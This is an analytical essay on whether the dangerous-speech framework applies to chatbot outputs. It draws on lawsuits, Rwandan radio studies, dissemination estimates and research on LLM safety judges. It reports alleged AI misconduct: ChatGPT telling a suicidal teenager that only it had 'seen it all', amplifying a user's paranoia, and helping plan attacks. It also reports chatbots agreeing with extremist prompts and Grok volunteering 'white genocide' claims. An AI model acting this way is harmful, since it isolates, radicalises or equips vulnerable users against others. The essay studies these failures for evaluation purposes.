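Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents his parents. Anything in those conversations that encouraged his suicide was not dangerous speech, however harmful it was, because the definition of dangerous speech does not cover self-harm.

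The case is still relevant to how a chatbot can change its audience. When Raine wrote that his brother was his best friend, ChatGPT replied that the brother had met only the version of Raine that Raine let him see, whereas the chatbot had "seen it all", according to a court filing quoted in McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill*. Isolation is one of the conditions that make people susceptible to dangerous speech. The family's lawyers chose these quotations, but if they are representative, the chatbot was drawing a lonely boy away from someone who might have contradicted it. The same kind of reply could make a user more receptive to a later message about an ethnic group.

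A Connecticut homicide falls outside the definition for a different reason. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* describes a suit by the estate of a woman whose son allegedly killed her after ChatGPT had amplified his paranoid delusions. Dangerous speech typically persuades people that they are under threat from a group, but nothing in the law firm's account suggests that the mother represented one.

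The Tumbler Ridge shooting fails on two counts. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother in a small town in British Columbia, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT* quotes one of the lawsuits alleging that the chatbot gave her "information, guidance, and assistance" to plan such an attack.

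Benesch's framework is about speech that makes people more willing to commit or condone violence, whereas assistance such as instructions makes them more able to commit it. Her definition, read literally, might still cover instructions, since a person who knows how to carry out an attack may be more likely to attempt one. But an analyst would learn almost nothing about how dangerous a weapons manual is by applying the framework's five elements to it. A speaker's charisma or a history of conflict between two groups can make a warning more persuasive, but they don't make instructions more effective.

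Thirty newer suits go further and allege that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to a Guardian report that Edelson PC (2026) reproduces. If so, the chatbot did more than assist. The victims would still have to belong to a group in the framework's sense, and attending the same school isn't enough. The classification could change if the conversations turned out to contain hostility toward a group that the students represented to her.

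A school stabbing in Finland in May 2025 passes the group test more easily. ASIS International reports that a 16-year-old boy stabbed three female classmates after spending months using a chatbot to refine his plan and a manifesto, and that the attack resembled other misogynist violence. The chatbot's help with planning was assistance, but the manifesto could itself be dangerous speech to anyone who read it later, with the boy as its speaker. It is impossible to tell from the published summary whether polishing his arguments with a chatbot also hardened his own conviction.

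This distinction also limits what we can learn from tests of whether chatbots will help plan violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes one in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and found that eight of ten popular chatbots would assist. The result is alarming, but a model could refuse every such request and still persuade a user that his neighbors deserve to suffer.

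### Were these people already disposed to violence?

Chail conceived his plan in early 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. The judge found that the idea of killing the Queen predated even his psychosis. A sceptic could reasonably say that people like him are already inclined to violence before they use a chatbot, which at most gives them company. Another GNET analysis, about chatbots that imitate famous murderers, finds no reason to believe that using them leads directly to violence. It compares them with violent video games, which research has not found to make the average player more violent.

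The relevant audience is a susceptible user, not the average one. Dangerous speech always needs a susceptible audience, so the message can't be dismissed because the user was already inclined to violence.

But the sceptic is right that a user's disposition to violence doesn't by itself show that the chatbot added anything. A message is dangerous only if it can raise the risk. If a man already has a 90 percent chance of attacking, nothing he reads can raise it by more than 10 percentage points, while the risk from someone at 5 percent could rise by up to 95. People who had already bought their weapons may therefore be poor examples of what chatbots can do, and users who are only curious may be the greater concern.

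The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that nine mainstream chatbots agreed uncritically in 25 percent of their replies to the curious user, compared with 14 percent for the convinced user and 20 percent for the user who wanted to act. This is a concern because the curious user has the most room to change. People close to acting may also be open to influence, since the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues raised signing mostly among those who were already sympathetic.

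OpenAI could investigate this with records it already has. When it withdrew the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, users moved to a less agreeable model at a time they hadn't chosen. The company could take users who had complained about an ethnic or religious group and compare how their messages changed over long conversations before and after the switch. If their hostility had grown faster with the more agreeable model, that would be evidence that agreement raises susceptibility in real people, though it would only cover what they wrote, not whether they became violent.

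### Who can see the conversation?

The GNET analysis of repeated sessions points out that in every case where somebody interrupted a person's radicalization, the process was at least partly visible. This is close to true by definition, because people can't interrupt a process they haven't noticed, but private chats do remove most of that visibility. A friend in a group chat may object to a violent remark or tell somebody about it, while a chatbot user has no such witness except the provider.

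In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). McHugh reports that about a dozen employees suggested telling the police. The company's leaders decided that the messages didn't meet their criteria and closed the account. Van Rootselaar then opened another, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the shooting.

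A provider can therefore know far more about an audience of one than any monitor knows about a radio station's listeners, and still misjudge that person. It can also raise false alarms. An employee who came across the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test prompts would have seen what looked like several committed extremists, but the users were all researchers.

Outsiders may get to read a conversation only after somebody has died. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released five days later, with passages about making weapons and a few other narrow portions redacted. OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Transcripts released through lawsuits can show how a conversation went before a killing. Analysts would also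 need conversations that began the same way but were not followed by violence, and lawsuits don't make those public.

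## How should dissemination be measured when many people receive similar outputs?

A private conversation with a chatbot has one reader, but a popular chatbot holds millions of conversations. If it gives a thousand people in one district roughly the same warning about their neighbors, the warning reaches about as many people as it would in a small newspaper, even though nobody published it and each reader may think nobody else has read it.

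In Benesch's framework, the spread of a message belongs to the medium element, which covers reach, repetition, credibility and alternatives. The questions about reach and repetition assume that somebody sends one message to many people.

To measure a chatbot's reach, an analyst has to decide which replies are similar enough to count as the same message, then add up the conversations in which they appear. The Dangerous Speech Project's guide contrasts a private conversation around a dinner table with a post on a public Facebook page that has many followers. A single chat is much closer to the dinner table, so scoring conversations one at a time would give nearly every output the lowest possible score, even though a chatbot can give similar replies to many people at once.

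The question about repetition assumes that the same people hear the message again and again. A radio station's listeners do, and they know that their neighbors are listening too. A chatbot user sees a claim repeatedly only by returning to the subject, and similar replies to other people don't repeat it for that user. If a claim appears in 10,000 replies, 10,000 people could have read it once or 100 people could have read it 100 times. Private replies also put less social pressure on people to go along with a message, since that pressure can begin only when users discuss the replies with each other.

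The medium's credibility and the audience's access to alternative sources need much less adjustment. People come to trust a medium through many unrelated messages, whether it is a newspaper or a chatbot that has given them correct advice about crop diseases. However, a chatbot is both a speaker and a medium, so an analyst shouldn't count the same trust under both elements. Villagers who get their news from one chatbot are in much the same position as the people in Myanmar for whom Facebook was effectively the internet.

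### What hate radio did in Rwanda

The best evidence on whether a mass medium contributes to violence between groups concerns RTLM, the Rwandan radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi. It went on air in July 1993 and soon became the most popular station in the country. Few people in rural areas read newspapers, so most Rwandans got their news only from the radio.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, and whether there is one should be unrelated to how the villagers feel about the Tutsi. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much of each village could receive RTLM and compared each of 1,065 villages with others in its district, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The measure of violence was the number of people prosecuted in local courts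 after the genocide. About 77,000 faced charges for organized violence, mostly in militias, and about 432,000 for violence as individuals.

Villages with better RTLM reception had more participants in the genocide. A one standard deviation increase in coverage, a typical difference between villages, was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM.

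Yanagizawa-Drott's study of the Rwandan radio station RTLM found that its broadcasts increased militia violence both in villages with reception and in villages whose neighbors had it. The indirect effect was larger, accounting for about 16,000 militia participants, compared with 6,000 for reception in people's own villages. Many of those 16,000 may never have heard the station, so a count of listeners would have missed most of its effect on the militias. The study found no similar spillover in violence by civilians outside the militias.

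Straus doubts that the radio station RTLM drove most of the killing in the Rwandan genocide (*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, condensed from a 2007 article). Its signal probably didn't cover the whole country, and violence started early in several areas that it may not have reached, although the genocide was national. Most of the killing took place in the first month, but the broadcasts became consistently inflammatory only from mid-May. The evidence on timing is thin, since only four of the 34 surviving transcripts that Straus analyzed definitely date from that first month. The United Nations tribunal listed about ten cases in which RTLM named people or places and attacks followed, mainly around the capital.

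Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered the most direct question, about 85 percent said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody in the survey named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after being asked in person, often by a local official or a group of violent men going from house to house. Prisoners had some motive to blame the radio instead of themselves, which makes their denials more credible, although they could also blame the authorities, and many did.

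The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If RTLM accounts for 10 percent of participants, 90 percent would have taken part without it. If a broadcast led a militia leader to recruit men at their doors, those men could still truthfully tell Straus that radio had not persuaded them. Straus's survey therefore could not detect the indirect effect that Yanagizawa-Drott found. Straus does accept that radio encouraged a small number of local leaders.

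Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree about where people could hear the station. Straus cites a technician's testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott uses data from a government agency that list it as the main transmitter, with 1,000 watts.

Later research has weakened the 10 percent estimate. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that coverage measures only who could have listened. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had a signal. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, also found that adding radio reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages left out of the calculation. Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, used newer data on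 coverage and participation. They found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. They suggest that broadcasts helped create the critical mass that started the killing in a particular place.

The effect on timing now looks better supported than the effect on numbers. Researchers can't agree on how many people the world's most studied hate radio station influenced, or even on where its signal reached. Their disagreement is useful to someone measuring a chatbot's reach because it shows how uncertain such estimates can be.

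Exposure is easier to measure for chatbots than for radio, because a provider's logs record which replies went to which accounts. Researchers don't have to estimate it from terrain, as they did for radio in Rwanda. But the logs don't record what users told their neighbors afterward, and in Rwanda that kind of contact may have mattered more than listening. It is also hard to find a comparison group when anyone with a phone can open the app. Researchers could instead compare people before and after a chatbot became fluent in their local language, or compare regions with and without a long outage.

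### Does it help that only those who ask receive the text?

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, argue that dissemination is less worrying with chatbots than with social media. The two researchers, from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, applied the six factors of the Rabat test to the hate-speech rules of six chatbots. They concluded that the extent of dissemination and the likelihood of harm "seem more remote". Social media users see hateful posts they never asked for, whereas a chatbot generally gives such text only to people who request it. Most limits on hate speech, if society needs them at all, should therefore apply to the systems that publish text rather than those that generate it.

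They state that this assumes alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as people want, works well enough that only users who request a kind of content receive it. Their executive summary is more cautious than the argument itself. In it, they describe only dissemination as less worrying and add that the other five factors, which include the likelihood of harm, don't so obviously change.

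The assumption fails whenever a chatbot makes a dangerous claim that the user didn't ask for, as Grok did when it answered a question about baseball with remarks about "white genocide". X also publishes each reply from Grok's public account as soon as the model has written it, so the only way to restrict publication is to restrict output. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama could reply that such an account is a publishing system and that their rule already covers it. That seems right, but it means that the same model would need different limits on X and in a private app.

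They are also too quick to take reassurance from the fact that users asked for the text. People who ask what a minority is plotting often already suspect it of plotting, so a medium that delivers hostile claims only to those who ask is very effective at reaching a susceptible audience. Dissemination may fall while the likelihood of harm per reader rises.

In January 2024, companies already seemed to distinguish between private and public uses of chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked five chatbots for the arguments behind controversial views and got them 94 percent of the time. When they asked for Facebook posts defending or opposing such views, they got them 39 percent of the time. They accept that companies may have reasons for the difference, such as limiting polarization on social media, but consider it a serious restriction on users.

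A year and a half later, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) tested eight newer models with 512 lawful but controversial prompts. Outright refusals had become rare, but most models were still more likely to produce abstract arguments than social media posts. The report suggests that companies may be more careful with text that seems meant for a wider public. Its executive summary neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier claim about dissemination. The finding blurs the boundary between generating and publishing, since a request for a Facebook post indicates that the user probably plans to post the text.

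### Counting exposures

Reposting can greatly increase the number of people who see a chatbot's claim. Suppose a chatbot holds 2,000,000 conversations about a tense ethnic dispute, and in 1 of every 1,000 it says that the minority is stockpiling weapons. The claim then appears in 2,000 conversations. If users repost 1 percent of those replies and each post reaches 5,000 readers, the 20 posts reach up to 100,000 people.

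| Route | Calculation | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Private replies | 2,000,000 × 0.001 | 2,000 |
| Reposts | 20 posts × 5,000 readers | 100,000 |

Even at this low rate, the claim appears in 2,000 private conversations, and reposting adds fifty times as many exposures. That ratio is the share of replies that users repost multiplied by the average number of readers per post, or 0.01 × 5,000, so it doesn't depend on how often the chatbot makes the claim. With 5,000 readers per post, public exposures outnumber private ones if users repost more than one reply in 5,000. To get a reliable total, an analyst should therefore focus on estimating the repost rate and the average readership. The average readership is especially hard to estimate, because a single post that reached a million people would add ten times as many exposures as all twenty posts in the example.

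This part of the calculation supports Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, because a rule that stopped all twenty posts would prevent 98 percent of the exposures without affecting any private conversations.

But the chatbot may not make the claim equally often to everyone. Suppose 20,000 of the conversations are with users already hostile to the minority, and their prompts lead the chatbot to make the claim 5 percent of the time. Suppose the rate in the other conversations is 0.05 percent.

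| Users | Conversations | Rate | Private exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,980,000 | 0.05% | 990 |

The overall rate is still almost exactly 1 in 1,000, but about half of the private exposures now occur in the 1 percent of conversations where the claim is most likely to do harm.

The comparison with reposts also changes. If 1 percent of the posts' 100,000 readers are as hostile as these users, the posts reach 1,000 hostile readers, no more than the private replies do. The share is probably higher among followers of people who repost such claims, so the posts may still matter more. But a fiftyfold difference in total exposures can disappear when the analyst counts only the most susceptible readers, and a rule about publication would not address the thousand private exposures.

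Repeated exposure is even more concentrated among hostile users. Suppose each user has ten of these conversations, so there are 2,000 hostile users and 198,000 others. If the conversations are independent, the chance that a hostile user sees the claim at least twice is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 8.6 percent, so roughly 172 of them would. Only about two of the 198,000 others would see it twice. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might well return to the subject with the same users, which would widen the gap.

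In practice, some of the 100,000 readers would see more than one post, and many would scroll past without reading. A reader who argues with the chatbot for ten minutes is probably more affected than one who glances at a screenshot, but the gap that Hackenburg and colleagues measured between conversations and written messages is tiny compared with a factor of fifty. An analyst should worry far more about who the readers are.

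### Do different people get the same message?

The calculation treats 2,000 separately written replies as one message. That would be wrong if each user got a different story, such as one about weapons, another about poisoned wells and a third about a stolen election.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models often give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. They took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every question 50 times. They then used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and to score pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

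Outputs from different companies' models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two models from another Chinese company, Alibaba, wrote the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three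 times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Nobody has measured how similar different people's answers to the same questions are to each other.

The criticism matters a great deal for dangerous speech. One reply might say that the minority is stockpiling weapons, and another might say that there is no evidence of it. The two could easily score as similar because they share nearly all their subject matter, even though only the first is dangerous.

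Schaeffer and colleagues also used a method that suits this purpose better. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time and had another model record what each answer compared time to. Although they dispute how the "hivemind" was measured, they found that 80.5 percent of the 750 answers mentioned a river, as did 85.1 percent of the answers that settled on a single metaphor. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, but the weaver cluster turned out to be minor. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced unusually uniform answers.

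An analyst could do the same with claims about a minority. People who know the area would write, in the local language, questions that a worried resident, a shopkeeper or a student might ask. The analyst would put each question to several chatbots many times and record every assertion about the group in the replies. If *pᵢ* is the share of assertions that make claim *i*, then exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*) gives the effective number of claims. Ten equally common claims give a value of 10, and a value near 1 means that nearly everyone gets the same claim. Schaeffer and colleagues got 1.86 for the single-metaphor answers about time.

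A low number can be good or bad, so the analyst has to look at which claim dominates. If a chatbot tells nearly everyone that the weapons rumor is false, the correction spreads as widely as a broadcast would, and that could be very valuable in a tense week.

Neither study used questions about ethnic conflict. Jiang and colleagues filtered toxic prompts out of their source material, and all their questions were in English. It is reasonable to expect some uniformity on tense subjects too, because companies train their models to handle them carefully, but finding out how much requires running the test.

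Similarity between companies' models would also affect the question about alternatives. A man who doubts one chatbot's warning may ask another. If it agrees, he will probably feel that he has checked the claim, although both chatbots may have learned it from the same web pages. Two neighbors who get the same answer on their own phones could also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

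### When one operator runs many accounts

A chatbot can make one message look like private advice to each of many people, whereas a network of fake accounts makes one operator look like many people who independently agree. Language models make such networks cheaper to run because they can give each account its own biography and its own way of phrasing a rumor. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, which counted at least 16 countries where people were using generative AI in 2023 to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence debate.

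Counting posts overstates the reach of these networks and is close to useless as a measure, because the accounts may mainly be reading and liking each other's posts. In 2024 Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts that it linked to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and some of their material presented radical Islam as a threat to liberal values in Canada. Meta thought that AI had probably written many of their comments. The network's Facebook pages had only about 500 followers, but the accounts also commented under posts by news outlets and politicians, where far more people could have seen them, so the follower count understates the network's reach.

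An analyst should try to count the real people who saw the material and how many separate accounts each of them saw it from. The second figure matters because five apparent strangers who report the same threat can be more convincing than one stranger who reports it five times. If the operator has varied the wording, software that looks for copied text will not link the posts, and shared claims, posting times and account histories will be better clues.

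AI-made material has also circulated during violence between groups. On 29 July 2024 a teenager fatally stabbed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. False rumors spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker, and rioters attacked mosques and hotels where asylum seekers were living. The Guardian reported that less than three hours after the stabbing, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated image of bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament. One of them waved a knife behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. The post had about 900,000 views within days.

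The picture suggests an attack on children by a religious group, and it appeared when people were already frightened and angry about an attack on children, so it would probably rank high on message, audience and context. Its effect is much harder to establish. The 900,000 views could include many people who lived abroad or were appalled by the image, and the rioters had plenty of other rumors to act on. Like the reach of RTLM's signal, a view count measures how many people could have been influenced. To learn more, researchers would have to ask rioters what they had seen and who had persuaded them to come, and compare their answers with those of people from the same streets who saw the image but stayed home.

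## Can the framework be used to label model outputs?

A popular chatbot writes far more text than any team of local experts could read. Companies therefore leave much of their safety checking to judge models, which are language models that read a text and a set of rules and return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that safety evaluation at scale depends almost entirely on such judges.

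A judge often sees only the text and perhaps the prompt, which is enough to assess only one of Benesch's five elements well. A label can record that a text accuses a group of planning an attack, whatever words it uses. This doesn't require a list of dangerous words, which the Dangerous Speech Project says nobody can draw up. It is much harder for a judge to label how dangerous the accusation is, because that depends on who reads it and where.

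### Turning the framework into a category

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling scheme for AI-generated text. The scheme cites Benesch directly, but it covers hate-based rhetoric rather than dangerous speech. The researchers studied whether AI can help with systematization, which means turning a vague concept into explicit, measurable parts before building a test for it. Evaluators often skip this step because it is slow.

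The work produces a "concept spec", which is a set of patterns. Each pattern is a sentence with blanks, along with definitions, a list of values that can fill each blank, and the theory that justifies including the pattern. Agarwal and colleagues made three specs for hate-based rhetoric.

They produced the first spec by giving OpenAI's o3 model a single prompt with the format and the criteria for a good spec. For the second spec, they had o3 play several roles. One agent searched the literature and wrote a report. Eleven simulated experts, including a human rights lawyer and a content moderator, then proposed patterns over several rounds while a moderator merged their suggestions. Finally, one agent drafted the spec and another criticized it until they had a finished version. The researchers made the third spec by hand, translating a 2018 codebook for posts on the social network Gab into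 the same format.

Both of o3's specs cite the dangerous speech framework as the main theory behind a pattern for calls to harm. The single-prompt version covers text that "calls for, encourages, or praises" a harmful action, and the annotator records the action, the group it targets and who is supposed to carry it out. The multi-agent version covers commands, threats, policy proposals and predictions that harm is inevitable or deserved.

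These patterns use only the framework's message element. The single-prompt version mentions the speaker and the audience, but only as people who might carry out the harm, and it has no blank for the speaker's influence or the audience's fears. Neither version covers past violence between the groups or how the text reached its readers.

The method makes this loss likely because its patterns describe illocutionary acts, such as ordering or praising, while Benesch defines dangerous speech by its perlocutionary force, its capacity to affect an audience. Agarwal and colleagues took the idea of patterns from earlier research based on Austin's theory of speech acts. Even a pattern attributed to Benesch's theory can therefore measure something other than this capacity.

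The handmade spec keeps more of the framework. Annotators using it must ask how the audience most likely to react understood the language at the time, and it cites a 2012 text by Benesch. But somebody labelling an old post from Gab can't ask its readers. The expert who scored the specs gave this one 1 out of 5 for how easily it could be turned into a measurement, and gave both of o3's specs 2. These scores cover the whole spec, not just the audience question. Agarwal and colleagues warn that they don't prove the human version is worse, since the original codebook wasn't meant for this format.

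They also tested how much the specs have in common. They had GPT-5.4 apply all three to 2,000 Gab posts, then tried to predict each spec's labels from another's. They scored the predictions as 1 − *CE*/*H*, where *H* is the uncertainty about a label beforehand and *CE* is the uncertainty left after seeing the other spec's labels. Scores range from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). The labels from o3's specs predicted those from the handmade spec with scores of only 0.35 and 0.36, so an evaluator could get quite different results from specs meant to describe the same concept.

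### Deportation, voting rights and bodily harm

The single-prompt spec counts deportation, loss of civil rights and economic harm alongside physical violence. The multi-agent list includes forced removal, denial of rights and segregation.

Used as a definition of violence, either list differs from Benesch's, which covers only direct bodily harm. A demand to take away a minority's vote is not a call to violence under her definition. Deportation is a closer case because officials or mobs may use force against people who refuse to leave, but a demand for deportation is not necessarily a demand to hurt anyone.

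Under Benesch's test, speech is dangerous if it can raise the risk of violence, whatever it demands. A politician who claims that a group is plotting a massacre and should lose the vote may persuade somebody to attack the group, so that speech is dangerous even though it never calls for violence. A dry proposal for stricter deportation rules may not raise the risk. Demands like these are reasonable warning signs, but an analyst still has to judge their effect.

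The handmade spec already allows a "call to violence" to take the form of exclusion or segregation, in the same entry that cites Benesch, so the broader list didn't start with o3. Including these forms is legitimate in a study of hate-based rhetoric, but reporting the share of outputs in this category as the rate of dangerous speech would be a mistake.

The pattern is also too narrow. The sentence "They are stockpiling weapons across the river" neither demands nor predicts harm to the people it accuses, so it wouldn't count as a call to harm. The multi-agent spec might still cover it as hateful text that portrays a group as an existential threat. The spec also has a pattern for unprompted predictions of violence, a sensible addition for chatbots. But that pattern cites research on bias, not Benesch, and wouldn't apply if the user had asked what the neighbors were plotting.

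### Labels from members of the target group

Two years earlier, Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) had asked members of a target group to help make the labels for *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*. The researchers worked with the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that combats hate and extremism, and studied Twitter posts about Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic.

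Three of the researchers, including members of the Asian community, turned the Dangerous Speech Project's guide into a codebook. Two Asian graduate students from outside the project then tested it on 100 posts and suggested changes. The codebook covers explicit mentions of violence and six indirect forms, such as dehumanization and blaming a whole group for the crimes of a few members. It excludes news reports, counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful or harmful speech) and people's accounts of attacks they suffered or witnessed. It also requires the speech to be "intended to direct harm", a condition Benesch doesn't impose.

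To find useful examples among 418,999 posts, the researchers searched for keywords drawn from the guide, such as "cockroaches" and "parasites". Software that looked for related words added others, including "beef", "yeast" and "use". These additions illustrate why a list of words can't identify dangerous speech, though the researchers used the list only to select 4,076 posts for closer study.

For the final labels, an early classifier picked 1,000 posts that seemed likely to provoke violence, and 120 people who identified as Asian labelled them, with three people labelling each post. Their reported agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for violence-provoking speech and 0.72 for hate. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

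The reported kappa of 0.66 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. At least two of the three annotators called 954 posts hateful. Of these, at least two annotators also called 246 violence-provoking and none called 173 violence-provoking, so exactly one annotator must have applied that label to the other 535. With that many split votes, kappa for all 1,000 posts could be no higher than about 0.27. The reported figure may describe a smaller set of posts.

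Verma and colleagues left the split posts out when they trained and tested their classifiers, which probably made the task easier. Even so, the best classifier for violence-provoking speech had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for hate speech. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly with the share of posts that should have been flagged and were, and its maximum is 1. The best classifier was right about 87 percent of the time. A program that never flagged anything would have done slightly better, because about 89 percent of the posts in this test were not violence-provoking.

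The classifiers mostly confused violence-provoking posts with posts that were merely hateful. Both kinds contained similar amounts of swearing and negative emotion, so the difference lay in how the words were combined.

A deeper problem with using these labels for dangerous speech is that the annotators belonged to the group under threat, whereas Benesch asks how a message affects the people it might turn against that group. Members of the target group can recognize slurs and threats that outsiders miss. But they are less able to judge what would persuade a frightened non-Asian reader, and they may not know the coded language their enemies use among themselves. A better panel would also include people who understand the likely audience, such as former members of extremist groups.

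Nobody appears to have published scores for current models on these anti-Asian posts, so the 2024 results don't show what current models can do. The closest recent comparison, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026), tested two older models, GPT-4o and a small Llama model from Meta, on labeling reports of antisemitic incidents. Clear definitions helped most with antisemitic rhetoric, while worked examples helped with actions such as assault. Current models probably handle the wording of the anti-Asian posts much better than the 2024 classifiers did, but they still wouldn't have information about who had read a post.

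### Giving the judge more context

A judge model can be given some of the context missing from the text it labels. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of context by pairing each potentially harmful request with one context in which answering would be safe and one in which it would be unsafe. Context strongly affected people's judgments. If it had no effect, the chance of seeing so large a difference would be below 1 in 10,000. Commercial models often disagreed with people, particularly about the safe contexts.

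Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists 900 items, made from 450 requests, with about 21 annotators per item. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 matched the majority of annotators on 78 to 89 percent of items, with GPT-4o lowest and Claude 3.5 Sonnet highest. A judge that ignored context would get one item wrong in every pair where the majority's judgment differed between contexts, so the better models evidently used at least some of the context.

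The benchmark's contexts cover details such as who is asking and why, but an analyst of dangerous speech also needs to know who will read the answer and what has happened between the groups. One result suggests that ordinary annotators may not consider context in this way when they judge hostile generalizations. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reused the benchmark's data, found that context did not significantly change people's judgments of requests that promote social stereotypes. With only about ten requests per category, the study could have missed a real effect. But annotators may also consider stereotypes wrong everywhere. That is a reasonable moral view, but it gives little help in estimating where stereotypes could lead to violence.

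Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judge models and separated two abilities that *CASE-Bench* doesn't isolate. One is learning new facts. They wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, and found that a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, a relative increase of about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. A glossary could therefore help a judge with new code words, such as a phone company's name that has become an ethnic slur. In a second set of 779 prompts and replies in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms didn't consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew them.

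The judges did badly at the other ability, following an unfamiliar definition of safety. They mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training, even when their instructions described a different one. Alloula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some judges did adapt, but it tested only four judges and one change, from a strict definition to a lenient one.

A judge prompted with Benesch's definition may instead apply its own idea of hate speech and label the result dangerous speech, which is a serious obstacle to using the definition in a prompt. An evaluator can check for this by running the same judge twice, once with a definition of hate speech and once with Benesch's. The test set should include insults that don't cause fear, as well as calmly worded rumors that cause fear without insulting anyone. If the labels barely change between runs, the judge isn't using Benesch's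 definition.

### Severity levels and hazard categories

The rules that Alloula and colleagues gave their judges follow the policies of frontier labs, citing Google and Microsoft. A judge assigns each text a category and then a level of severity, which together determine whether the text is safe. For example, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" belongs to the category "violence and hate", but its severity is low because it only gives neutral information, so the judge should call it safe.

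Rating severity separately from topic improves on a keyword filter, and it should keep a lot of history and journalism from being flagged. But this severity rating depends only on the text, while Benesch's scale also depends on the setting. A judge could easily give a low rating to a calm report that the neighbors are hiding weapons, because it resembles neutral information, in the very setting where it is most likely to start a riot.

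Older hazard categories have no obvious place for such a message either. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reproduces two taxonomies with 41 categories in total, and none is called incitement. The nearest include toxic language, social stereotypes, false information and "leading users to perform unethical or illegal actions". A false rumor that the neighbors have weapons would fit under false information. But if they really did have weapons, an inflammatory warning could be accurate, polite and still dangerous, and would be hard to classify.

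### False alarms and missed warnings

Labels based only on text can flag harmless material that contains dangerous words. A student who asks about the Cambodian genocide should be able to read the Khmer Rouge slogan "What is infected must be cut", and a journalist may need to quote a politician's threat in order to condemn it. In its 2018 guide, the Dangerous Speech Project said that computers couldn't distinguish hate speech from a post denouncing it. By 2024, Verma and colleagues' classifier could separate violence-provoking posts from counterspeech. *XSTest* tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks it as saturated, which normally means that the best models have little room left to improve. Refusing a prompt and labelling an output are different tasks, but mistaking harmless text for dangerous text has probably become less common.

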